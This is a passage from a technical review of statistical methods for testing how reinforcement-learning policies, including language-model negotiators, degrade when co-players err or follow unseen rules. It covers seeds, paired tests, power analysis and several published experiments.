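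A Melting Pot score is a return, so a low one may only mean that the background population is hard to play with. To calculate a generalisation gap, researchers also need the learners' score with their training partners. To calculate regret, they need a separate reference agent trained with the background population, because the rules forbid the agents under test from training with it. The suite also has no adjustable parameter like ε. Its strength is that it tests all algorithms with the same unfamiliar agents. In their benchmark experiments, Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each substrate, with a billion steps of experience for each agent.

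### Training seeds, episode seeds and noise seeds

Three training runs may look ample if each is followed by thousands of test episodes. Whether they are depends on where chance enters the experiment, and it enters through three kinds of seed:

- A training seed fixes the network's initial weights, its exploratory actions and the order in which training uses the data. A new training seed yields a new policy.
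- An episode seed fixes the starting positions, the chance events in the environment and, if the policy is random, the learner's own draws during one test episode.
- A noise seed fixes which of the co-player's actions noise replaces, and what replaces them.

Rerunning training with the same seed may still give a somewhat different policy. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that exact repeatability is often impractical on graphics processors and advises researchers to plan for the variation instead.

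*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a single laboratory rat and the algorithm, with its settings, to a subspecies. Testing one agent many times reveals little about the algorithm, just as running one rat through a maze a thousand times reveals little about its subspecies. Agents trained with the same algorithm differ because their networks start with different random weights and each agent gathers its own experience.

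The arithmetic is simple. Suppose n training runs give n policies, and experimenters test each for m episodes. Let σ_p be the standard deviation of the policies' true average returns and σ_e that of a single policy's returns from episode to episode. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the overall mean is

SE = √(σ_p²/n + σ_e²/(nm)).

More episodes shrink only the second term. With σ_p = 10 and σ_e = 30:

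| Training runs | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 2.7 |

With five policies, the standard error can't fall below 10/√5 ≈ 4.5, however many episodes they play. Twenty policies with 20 episodes each give a much smaller one with about a twelfth as many episodes. Mistakenly treating the 5,000 episodes as independent observations would give a standard error of √(1000/5000) ≈ 0.45, a tenth of the true figure, and make almost every difference look significant.

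The variation between policies is often large. In Singh (2026), *Territory Paint Wars*, ten policies trained in the same way won between 55.7% and 93.9% of their games against a random opponent. That range is far wider than the uncertainty about any one policy's win rate. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, similarly distinguishes the 200 questions in a test from 200 independent training seeds.

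Whether the unit of measurement is the episode or the training run depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how often one trained policy will crash can find out by running enough episodes. It needs more training runs only if it wants to make a claim about the method, such as that PPO is less robust than a planner or that training with noisy scripts helps.

If researchers test policies with co-players that follow three new driver rules and want to generalize to other new rules, the sample of three rules limits them, even if they trained 100 policies. They can either restrict the conclusion to those three rules or test with more.

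### Shared test seeds and paired differences

If one policy gets easier starting positions than another, the difference between their scores is partly luck. Testing every policy with the same episode and noise seeds removes some of this luck, because they all face the same starting positions and the same slips.

Two learners that start an episode with the same seed may still face different random errors from the script. Suppose the simulator draws a random number whenever two cars come near each other. If one learner keeps its distance, it causes fewer draws, so after a few seconds the random numbers that decide the script's errors are no longer the same for both learners. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes how to prevent this by tying each draw to a labelled event instead of to its place in a sequence. For action noise, the simulator can compute a number U_t between 0 and 1 from the episode,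 the co-player and the time step, and replace the action whenever U_t < ε. Every step that has an error at ε = 0.1 then also has one at ε = 0.2, so differences along the degradation curve come from the added errors and not from a fresh draw. Common random numbers help to the extent that the two outcomes are positively correlated, and *Luck Is Not Skill* gives a counterexample in which they do not reduce variance.

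The most useful pairing is between a policy and itself. The drop belongs to a particular policy, D_i = J(π_i, μ) − J(π_i, ν), so the analysis should calculate it for each policy before averaging. Here are five invented training runs:

| Policy | Training co-player | Changed co-player | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 71 | 21 |
| 2 | 78 | 60 | 18 |
| 3 | 85 | 61 | 24 |
| 4 | 96 | 79 | 17 |
| 5 | 69 | 49 | 20 |
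| Mean | 84 | 64 | 20 |

The returns vary a good deal between policies, with standard deviations of 10.8 and 11.4, but the drops have a standard deviation of only 2.7. A 95% confidence interval for the mean drop D̄ is D̄ ± t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the drops and t is 2.78 for n = 5 runs. This gives an interval from 16.6 to 23.4. Treating the two columns as separate samples, without matching the scores that belong to the same policy, would widen the interval to between 3.7 and 36.3.

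Pairing across different agents is less certain to help. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, ran an economic simulation in which a government learns its tax policy, with and without a universal basic income among its options, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. The two versions' outcomes had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 across seeds. In one setting, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with the runs paired by seed, and from −0.097 to 0.018 with the same runs treated as independent. If the two versions have equal variances and correlation ρ, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ), which is ten times as many runs at ρ = 0.9.

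Sharma's two versions shared an algorithm and differed in one option. PPO and DreamerV3, by contrast, would use the random numbers from a shared training seed in entirely different computations, so there is little reason to expect their results to be correlated. Pairing runs gains nothing when the correlation is zero and does harm when it is negative, as Sharma notes. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) treats training runs as unpaired when comparing algorithms. That is the safer default for different agent types, which can still be tested on the same episodes.

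### Intervals that respect the nesting

The t-based interval assumes that the drops have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but they often don't, because a few runs fail outright or the runs fall into two groups. A popular alternative is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the results. For nested data, the analyst should draw policies with replacement and keep each policy's scores at all noise levels together. The analyst then calculates the mean drop for each of, say, 10,000 such samples and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of those means. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* resamples 50 training seeds 50,000 times in this way. Drawing individual episodes from one pool would repeat the mistake of counting episodes as independent.

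If every policy also meets the same sample of co-players, the analyst can resample both the policies and the co-players. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) does this in a study of unfamiliar partners.

With five policies, the bootstrap interval is too narrow, at only about 63% of the width of the t interval. A sample of five understates the spread, by a factor of √(4/5) in this calculation, and the bootstrap doesn't allow for uncertainty about the spread, as the t interval does by using 2.78 in place of 1.96. Colas and colleagues found in 2019 simulations that bootstrap tests reported far too many false differences unless there were more than 40 runs, and they advise against the bootstrap below 50 runs. Agarwal and colleagues found good intervals with as few as ten runs. The two results are compatible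 because Agarwal and colleagues pooled 26 games, so ten runs gave them 260 scores, and they resampled separately within each game. They too say that the bootstrap is less useful for a small number of runs on a single task. A robustness study with one game and five policies therefore has to rely on the t interval, and it should show all five drops.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a permutation test, which is another option for paired data. The test assumes that, if there were no true effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. It tries every combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. Five differences have 32 sign combinations. Even when all five differences have the same sign, two combinations are as extreme as the observed result (all positive and all negative), so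 the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Five paired runs therefore cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold in this test, however large the effect.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Outliers affect it less than they affect the mean, and it varies less from sample to sample than the median. In robustness tests, however, an outlier may be the result that matters most. Suppose eight policies have drops of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 45. The interquartile mean is 4 and the mean is 9, but you can't tell from either that seven policies lost little and one collapsed. The interquartile mean should therefore be reported with the individual results or the share of policies that fail. It should also be calculated from each policy's drop, because trimming the scores from the two conditions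 separately may discard different policies in each.

The share of policies that fail also needs a confidence interval. If one of eight policies collapses, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, for the underlying failure rate is 2% to 47%. If none collapses, the upper limit is still 43% with five policies and 7.1% with 50.

### Testing the difference between two drops

Suppose ten model-based policies lose 12 points on average when the co-player changes, with a 95% interval from 2 to 22, and ten model-free policies lose 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 18. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that only the model-based agent is sensitive to the change. The two drops differ by 4 points, and the interval for that difference runs from about −9 to 17, so the model-free drop may be as large as the model-based one.

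The claim that one agent degrades more than another concerns the quantity

Δ = [J_A(μ) − J_A(ν)] − [J_B(μ) − J_B(ν)],

so the test should be on Δ. The analyst calculates a drop for each policy and then compares the two groups of drops with an ordinary two-sample test. Welch's version of the t-test is suitable because it doesn't assume that both agent types have equally variable drops.

Checking whether the two intervals overlap can mislead in the opposite direction. If the mean drops are 20 (14 to 26) and 10 (4 to 16), again with ten policies of each type, the intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is about 2 to 18, which excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference when two intervals overlap.

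Even a well-conducted test of Δ does not correct for differences in baseline return. An agent with a low baseline has less to lose, and Simmons and colleagues warn that changes from different baselines are not directly comparable. Reporting each agent's return with the changed co-player alongside Δ shows whether the agent that loses less also performs better.

Studies of this kind also run many tests. Comparing two agents at six noise levels and against four held-out families takes ten tests, and comparing three agents in pairs takes thirty. If there were no true differences and 20 of the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends correcting the intervals or controlling the expected share of false findings. Naming a single main comparison before the experiment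 loses less statistical power than correcting dozens of comparisons.

### How many training runs are enough

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose each of two agent types has n policies, σ is the standard deviation between policies and δ is the true difference between the types. The difference between the two sample means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Hence δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

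n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16(σ/δ)² for each agent type.

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 runs of each type, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 64. By the same formula, five runs of each type can detect only differences of √(16/5) ≈ 1.8 standard deviations or more. This is optimistic because the formula treats σ as known. A t-test has to estimate σ from the same runs, which raises the figure to about 2.0.

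*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training models with reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds in each arm, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. According to the guide, almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) showed how much results vary with the seed and called for many more trials. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer report that every deep reinforcement-learning paper reviewed in the 2017 work had used five seeds or fewer. They also compared two sets of five seeded runs of the same program on a simulated running robot and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues still found 3 to 10 runs to be the norm. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation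 Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and proposed a common protocol.

Small experiments also miss real effects. In another example from 2018, Colas and colleagues compared two exploration methods and estimated that a difference as large as the one they had observed would be missed 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten.

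*CRAX* (2026) measured how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added, training each of its baseline methods with 20 seeds in eight simulated environments. The half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank only slightly after that. In two environments, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree. In the hardest environments, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds because training occasionally failed.

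When a study compares drops, the σ in the formula is the standard deviation of the drop. If the returns before and after the change each have standard deviation σ_J and their correlation across policies is ρ, the drop has standard deviation σ_J√(2(1 − ρ)). To detect a difference of half of σ_J between two agents' drops, a study needs about 13 runs of each type at ρ = 0.9, 64 at ρ = 0.5 and 128 at ρ = 0. A robustness comparison can therefore need fewer runs than a comparison of returns, or twice as many.

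The drop may vary widely between training runs, because policies with equal training scores can react very differently to a change, as the constant cooperator and the tit-for-tat learner did when noise flipped some of the script's moves. If half of all training runs produced each kind of policy, three runs would all produce the same kind a quarter of the time, and the experimenter would report a precise but wrong average drop.

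Nobody knows the standard deviation of the drop before running the experiment, so researchers estimate it from a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests around ten seeds. In 2018, Colas and colleagues recommended at least 20, because small samples tend to underestimate the standard deviation. In their example, a study that needed 17 runs of each type could appear to need only 7 after an unlucky pilot of five. They therefore recommended running more seeds than the calculation gives.

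## Random errors in the co-player's actions

Fully measuring how a policy's performance degrades as its co-player errs more often requires a frozen policy, a scripted co-player that errs at several known rates, and enough training runs to average over. Few published experiments have all three. In most tests with erring co-players, the co-player is a trained agent, the learner keeps learning during the test, or the noise also disturbs the learner's own actions.

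### Scripted opponents that sometimes act at random

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches this case. It uses SMAX, a simulated battle game in which a learned team fights a larger scripted army, for example five marines against six. The scripts differ in whom the enemy attacks, where it moves and whether it shoots. The teams trained against ten combinations of script and starting distance, and were tested on those ten plus five new ones. At each step, each enemy took a random valid action instead of its scripted one with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4.

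Kim and colleagues compared MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, with their own method, LEICA, which adds a reward for moves that influence what the enemy does later. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over 40 training runs per method (eight seeds in each of five battles). The first row comes from the paper's main experiment, which had no noise.

| Chance of a random enemy action | MAPPO, training scripts | LEICA, training scripts | MAPPO, held-out scripts | LEICA, held-out scripts |
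|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 76.1 | 19.7 | 55.1 |
| 0.1 | 27.8 | 71.3 | 24.1 | 68.1 |
| 0.2 | 64.0 | 83.7 | 55.4 | 81.9 |
| 0.4 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 93.1 | 96.2 |

At a noise level of 0.4, both LEICA and MAPPO win nearly every battle, because an enemy army that departs from its script so often fights badly. MAPPO's generalisation gap on the training scripts is then −42 points, but this reflects the enemy's weakness and isn't evidence that the policy is robust. Heavy noise also hides differences between methods, as LEICA's lead over MAPPO falls from 43.5 points at 0.1 to 0.8 points at 0.4.

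The paper doesn't explain the odd fall in MAPPO's win rate from 53.7% to 27.8% at the lowest noise level. A few errors may upset the learned team's plan well before they weaken the enemy. At least one of the six enemy units receives a random action in 47% of steps (1 − 0.9^6), although the army still follows its script in nine actions out of ten. A manoeuvre timed to the script could therefore fail. MAPPO's win rate rose slightly against the held-out scripts, where it probably had no well-fitted manoeuvre for the errors to disrupt.

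This explanation assumes that the noise began only after training, which is unclear from the paper. LEICA's extra reward exists only during training, and the experiment was meant to disturb the predictions behind that reward, so the enemies may well have been making random errors during training too. In that case, the dip would show that MAPPO learns poorly against slightly noisy enemies, not that a trained policy fails when its enemies become noisy.

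Kim and colleagues also tested errors by the learned team, replacing its actions at the same rates. MAPPO's win rate against the training scripts was 52.2% at an error rate of 0.1, 39.6% at 0.2 and 29.4% at 0.4. Against the held-out scripts, it was 18.4%, 2.7% and zero. At an error rate of 0.4, the win rate was 96% when the enemy made the errors, compared with 29% when the learned team did.

Many robustness studies perturb only the learners' actions or sensors, and their results can't replace tests with co-players that make errors. Results for one kind of perturbation don't even reliably predict results for another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments on learned teams that controlled robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They found that policies robust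 to action noise on every agent could still fail when a single agent had noisy observations.

### From one wrong step to recovery or a chain of errors

In a grid game from *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, it is easy to see what state an error leads to and how the learner responds. Two agents move around a 9 × 9 grid, pick up a stag or a hare by stepping on it, and score when they meet. Two stags earn each agent 4, and two hares earn each agent 2. If only one agent brings a stag, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 2. The hares are close to the starting points, and the stags are in the corners.

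Suppose both agents have fetched stags, and the partner takes one wrong step onto a hare and now carries that instead. If the learner meets it anyway, the learner gets 0 instead of 4. But the learner can see what its partner is carrying, so it could also fetch a hare and get 2, or wait while the partner returns to a corner. A learner whose partner always brought a stag in training has had little reason to learn either response. A learner that collects hares needs neither, since it gets 2 whatever the partner brings, and the partner's errors can only delay the meeting.

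The paper trained pairs of agents with different degrees of risk aversion. In the tests, with probability δ, it replaced the partner's action with a fixed one, such as always moving in the same direction. The most risk-averse pairs had learned to hunt hares and kept most of their return at every value of δ. The less cautious pairs had learned to hunt stags, and their return fell steeply in relative terms as δ rose. But the stag pairs started from a team return of about 60 and the hare pairs from about 20, so a stag pair could lose two-thirds of its return and still match a hare pair that lost nothing.

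The paper's other game, Overcooked, requires closer coordination. Two cooks in a small kitchen must put three onions in a pot, collect the finished soup with a plate and deliver it, without getting in each other's way. At noise level δ = 0.3, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the other types kept less than 40%. Their partners were also trained agents rather than scripts. The paper used one training seed and 200 test episodes per noise level, so its figures describe particular policies rather than the training methods.

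A fixed wrong action is a harsher disturbance than a random one. Suppose the partner needs to walk right and the fixed action is "left". At δ = 0.3, it moves right 70% of the time and left 30% of the time, so it advances 0.4 squares per step on average. If the replacement were drawn uniformly from the game's six actions, errors to the left and right would cancel and the partner would advance 0.7 squares per step on average. The paper uses fixed actions for this reason. A co-player that repeated its last action or reacted a few steps late would also make errors that don't cancel, but none of these studies tests either.

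The harm from a partner's errors also depends on how much of the work the learner leaves to that partner. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which two players share a reward of 1 if at least one of them makes an effort, and each player's effort reduces only its own payoff. Training can lead to one player doing nearly all the work. If that player then fails to act with probability q, the free-rider loses q on average. If both players had been working, they would still have received the full reward when one of them failed. Qu and colleagues tested unfamiliar partners rather than partners that make errors, but a free-rider is vulnerable to any partner that stops contributing.

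At the other extreme, a learner that makes little use of its co-player's behaviour loses little when that behaviour becomes erratic. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) may contain an example. The other agent normally moved by a fixed distance between encounters, and the experiment added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20% to 100% of that distance. The paper's method, LILI, learns to represent the other agent's strategy, and its reward declined slightly as the noise grew. SAC, a standard model-free algorithm, scored about the same at every noise level, but always well below LILI, so its stability is no reason to prefer it. Each result comes from only three seeds, and the agents seem to have trained with the noise as well.

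Li and colleagues measure recovery, which they call resilience, separately. They start an episode in a state that noise has already disturbed, then let it continue without noise. With a scripted co-player, an experimenter could also force a single error at a chosen step, after which the script follows its rules again. Comparing the return with that of an undisturbed episode from the same seed would show how much one error reduces the return, including any further loss caused by the learner's response.

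### Errors that provoke retaliation

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learner's response to an error can reduce scores far more than the error itself, as in the tit-for-tat example. Mahadew and Shock measured scores in this game at flip probabilities from 0 to 0.35, equivalent to ε from 0 to 0.70.

The agents in this study are planners based on active inference, not frozen reinforcement-learning policies. Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its situation and chooses actions for both their expected payoff and the information they provide. The agents keep learning the opponent's rule during the match by counting how it responds to each situation. One version treats the opponent's visible move as a noisy sign of a hidden intention, and is given the probability that noise flips a move. The other version treats every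 move as intended. The noise flips both players' moves, so the results combine the effects of the opponent's errors and the agent's own.

The following scores come from the paper's parameter search, in which the agents played a scripted tit-for-tat opponent. Each score is the average payoff per round over five matches of 1,000 rounds. Both planners infer intentions, but the first looks three rounds ahead and the second looks just one round ahead.

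| Flip probability | Three-round planner | Rounds of mutual cooperation (three-round planner) | One-round planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.96 | 95% | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 2.78 | 82% | 1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.57 | 63% | 1.62 |
| 0.15 | 2.37 | 38% | 1.85 |
| 0.20 | 2.28 | 24% | 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 2.22 | 15% | 2.15 |
| 0.30 | 2.26 | 16% | 2.26 |
| 0.35 | 2.32 | 18% | 2.32 |

The three-round planner takes into account that tit-for-tat will return its cooperation, but noise removes most of the benefit. The one-round planner considers only the current round, in which defection scores more, so it defects and tit-for-tat defects in return. Noise more than doubles its score, because tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates by accident or in response to the planner's own accidental cooperation, and the planner usually defects in that round and scores 5. From a flip probability of 0.30 upwards, the two planners score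 the same, close to the 2.25 that two random players would average. An experiment at that noise level alone would therefore find no difference between a good policy and a bad one.

Inferring intentions made little difference to the score in this search. With its own best settings, the version that takes moves at face value came within 0.05 of the three-round planner's score at every noise level. Mahadew and Shock report that inferring intentions gave a consistent advantage against tit-for-tat in the main experiment, which used 30 repetitions of 5,000 rounds and flip probabilities up to 0.25.

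By contrast, two intention-inferring agents playing each other cooperated in about 60% of rounds at a flip probability of 0.10, but in only 25% at 0.15. An accidental defection can lead one agent to infer that the other has turned hostile, so it defects on purpose. The other agent correctly recognises this defection as deliberate and retaliates. Both then add these defections to their counts, which lowers their estimates of future cooperation and makes further retaliation easier to trigger.

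Mahadew and Shock link the collapse to how far ahead the agents plan, which is five rounds in self-play. At a flip probability of 0.10, the agents had learned that a cooperating partner would intend to cooperate again in the next round with probability 0.907, which gives 0.907^5 ≈ 0.61 over five rounds. At 0.15, the learned probability was 0.761, or about 0.26 over five rounds, so the agents expected a deliberate defection within their planning horizon and acted on that expectation. The predicted and actual cooperation rates agree closely, although the comparison covers only three noise levels. Tit-for-tat also retaliates, but its rule is fixed, and cooperation with it declined more gradually. In this respect, a scripted co-player is a milder test than one that is also learning.

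Retaliation matters less when nobody can gain by betraying a cooperator. In the paper's version of the stag hunt, each player does best when both cooperate, and performance in self-play declined gradually.

Cooperation rates can also be a misleading measure of how well agents score. Win-stay-lose-shift is a script that repeats its move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Against an opponent that always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the opponent receives 5 and 1 in turn. The average is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. The agents learned to always defect against this script whenever there was noise, so mutual cooperation collapsed while their scores stayed high.

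Strategies designed to handle random errors can do well in noisy matches, but they can be slow to run. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament in which each action had a 5% chance of being flipped. The noise broke up a cluster of strategies that had cooperated with one another. DBS, which is designed to account for noise, won the tournament but took six times as long to run as one of the top trained strategies.

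### The fully random co-player

At ε = 1, the co-player acts entirely at random instead of following its script. This setting is often the hardest for a team, because a random partner contributes little to a joint task. But a random opponent is usually easy to beat, so the difficulty of the task can't explain a learner's loss to one.

In Territory Paint Wars, Singh's two-player game on a 10 × 10 grid, an agent got worse against a random opponent as training continued. Players claim tiles by moving onto them and can permanently lock the tile they occupy. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two PPO agents against each other in self-play, so the random opponent was not a noisy version of any script they had trained with. After 8,000 episodes, the agent under test won 73.5% of its games against a player that chose every action at random. After 12,000 episodes, it won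 21.6%. Its win rate in self-play stayed near 50% throughout because its training opponent was changing along with it, so the decline was visible only in games against an outside opponent.

Singh describes the final state as a Nash equilibrium between two over-specialised policies, meaning that neither agent could gain by changing its policy alone. This can't be correct if only winning and losing count, because in a symmetric two-player game where one side's win is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy wins at least as often as it loses against every opponent, including a random one. But the training reward also included 0.5 for each new lock, so two locks added as much as the bonus for a win, and the agents may have become good at something other than winning.

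The evidence for the collapse comes from a single training run. In a follow-up, Singh replaced the learning opponent with a random player in 20% of training episodes and trained ten agents with different seeds. After 12,000 episodes, they won an average of 77.1% of their games against the random player, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The best agent won more than 90%, which shows how much the collapsed agent was losing through its own play. But the experiment can't show how often such collapses occur, because only one run used pure self-play. The 77.1% is also an in-distribution score, because the agents had trained against the random player.

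Mixing in random opponents was not enough by itself, either. In another run, Singh kept the mixing but stopped rescaling the observations to a common range. At one point in training, the agent had won 97–100% of its recent self-play games, but it finished with a 12.6% win rate against the random player. None of these agents faced an opponent that erred only some of the time, so their results don't show how they would have done at ε = 0.05 or 0.2.

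## Co-players that follow unseen rules

A larger change in co-players' rules does not reliably cause a larger drop in a policy's performance. Some model-free policies have failed against opponents weaker than the ones they trained with, while others seem to have performed just as well when an unfamiliar agent joined their team.

### An attacker that should have been easier

In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used a game with a known perfect strategy. An attacker has pieces on a board with levels 0 to K and wins by getting a piece to level K. On each turn, the attacker divides the remaining pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level.

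A piece at level i is worth 2^−(K−i), which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. The sum of these values is the potential of the position. If the potential starts below 1, the defender can win by always destroying the set with the higher potential. The surviving set has at most half of the total, and moving its pieces up a level doubles that, so the potential never rises. A piece at level K would be worth 1 by itself, so no piece ever gets there.

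The optimal attacker splits the potential as evenly as it can. Raghu and colleagues also wrote a weaker attacker that splits it unevenly, leaving 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% in the smaller set. If the defender replies correctly, the starting potential of 0.95 used in this experiment stays at 0.95 after an even split, but falls to 0.76 after a 40–60 split and to 0.19 after a 10–90 split. Each correct move against the weaker attacker therefore gives the defender more room for error, and the right choice should also be easier to see.

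Even so, defenders that trained against the optimal attacker did clearly worse against the weaker one. The same perfect strategy beats both attackers, so neither a harder task nor an outdated best response explains the drop. The likely cause is that these defenders saw only near-even splits in training and got little feedback to correct their responses to lopsided ones. Raghu and colleagues also had their networks choose between destroying an empty set and destroying a set with a single piece. The networks sometimes chose the empty set, and did so more often on taller boards.

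Defenders that trained alongside a learning attacker handled the uneven splits noticeably better on average over eight seeds, although they had not trained against that script either. A learning attacker makes mistakes, so these defenders had presumably encountered a wider range of splits.

### Language models that negotiate and sell

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, studied the same weakness in language models that they trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate. Two agents divide a set of books, hats and balls, and each has its own private values for the items. Each agent receives the value of its share if they agree on a division, and nothing if they don't. Such negotiators are usually trained against a counterpart with frozen weights, which has the same role as the script in earlier examples.

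What Wang and colleagues call the static-counterpart mismatch is the generalisation gap averaged over a range of new counterparts. They also rewrite it as a covariance. Let τ be a whole conversation, R(τ) the learner's reward for it, μ the training counterpart and ν a new one. The weight

w(τ) = Π ν(b_t | h_t) / μ(b_t | h_t),

with the product taken over the counterpart's turns, is the factor by which the conversation becomes more or less likely when ν replaces μ. Here b_t is what the counterpart says and h_t is the conversation so far. The learner's own probabilities cancel because its policy is the same in both cases. Averaging R(τ)w(τ) over training conversations therefore gives the return with ν. Since the weights average 1,

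J(π, μ) − J(π, ν) = Cov(R, 1 − w).

With several new counterparts, w is the average of their weights. The gap is positive when conversations that had high reward in training tend to become rarer.

Suppose the scripted driver at the junction brakes in 98% of episodes and the learner always pulls out. The learner earns 1 when the driver brakes and an average of −4.5 when the driver carries on, so its overall average is 0.89. If a new driver brakes in only half of episodes, those with braking have a weight of 0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.51 and those without it have a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25. The covariance has a magnitude of 2.64, which equals the fall in the learner's average from 0.89 to −1.75.

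The formula measures the whole gap, whatever its cause. A counterpart that refuses almost every offer from anybody also makes high-reward conversations rare, so a positive covariance does not prove that the learner was exploiting quirks of its training counterpart. The formula also requires the training counterpart to have had some chance of doing everything the new one does (Wang and colleagues state this condition the other way round). Language models that sample their words normally satisfy this requirement, but deterministic scripts often don't. For example, if the scripted driver always brakes, every training episode gives a reward of 1 and the covariance is zero, but the constant-speed car still lowers the learner's reward by 5.5.

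One learner was Qwen-3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, which trained with a fixed copy of the same base model. Wang and colleagues then froze the learner and paired it with two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, in 1,000 new scenarios. The learner had reached agreement with its training counterpart in 86.5% of scenarios, compared with 52.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43.1% with GLM-5.2 and 17.9% with a copy of itself.

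The return depends on how much the learner gets when it agrees, as well as how often it agrees. Multiplying the agreement rate by the learner's average share of the value available to it gives approximately the return. The table shows this product for the 4B learner and for a 9B learner trained in the same way against a fixed Qwen-3.5-9B.

| Counterpart in the test | 4B: agreement | 4B: own value, all scenarios | 9B: agreement | 9B: own value, all scenarios |
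|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training counterpart | 86.5% | 23% | 89.7% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.3% | 24% | 59.6% | 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.1% | 18% | 79.4% | 29% |
| Copy of itself | 17.9% | 10% | 56.3% | 34% |

The 4B learner made far fewer deals with DeepSeek than with Qwen but got more out of each one, so its return hardly changed. The 9B learner's agreement rate was only 10 points lower with GLM than with Qwen, but its return fell by more than half because its share of the available value in its deals dropped from 76% to 36%. It had apparently learned to press demands that Qwen accepted and stronger models did not. The 9B results are therefore better evidence of mismatch, even though the 4B learner's agreement rate fell further.

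Agreement rates between copies of a model also need careful interpretation, because two hard bargainers may deadlock even if each does well with others. DeepSeek, without any of this training, reached agreement with its own copy in only 75.3% of scenarios. A 9B learner trained against DeepSeek agreed with its own copy in 46.2% of scenarios, yet it earned about as much with GLM, which it had not encountered in training, as with DeepSeek (52% and 53% of the available value). Training against a fixed counterpart therefore does not always produce a gap in performance with a new one, at least when the two counterparts are of similar strength.

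Wang and colleagues' method, IB-RL, trains both negotiators at once, each on its own reward, and sometimes pairs each with an earlier version of the other. The two 9B agents it produced reached agreement with GLM in 94.8% and 92.9% of scenarios. They had still adapted to each other to some extent, since they agreed in 97.4% of scenarios when paired together but in only about 71% when each negotiated with a copy of itself.

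The paper's other task is a sales call in which the learner tries to get a customer's permission to add them on the messaging app WeChat. For the test, another language model, GPT-5.5, played customers from 500 written profiles, taking three calls per profile. A profile counted as a success if at least one of its calls succeeded. A 9B learner trained against DeepSeek alone succeeded with 84.6% of profiles, while one trained against a pool of three customers (DeepSeek, GLM and a large Qwen model) succeeded with 64.2%. Per call, the rates work out at 53% and 32%.

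Wang and colleagues suggest that training with the other two customers interfered with what the learner had picked up from DeepSeek. But the pool-trained learner also scored barely above the 62.8% it had reached before this training, when it had only imitated transcripts of real calls. It may have learned little from any of the three customers, since each supplied only a third of its roughly 12,000 training conversations. Training against a stronger model did not always help either. A 4B learner scored 22.4% after training against DeepSeek and 37.2% after training against a customer model of its own size.

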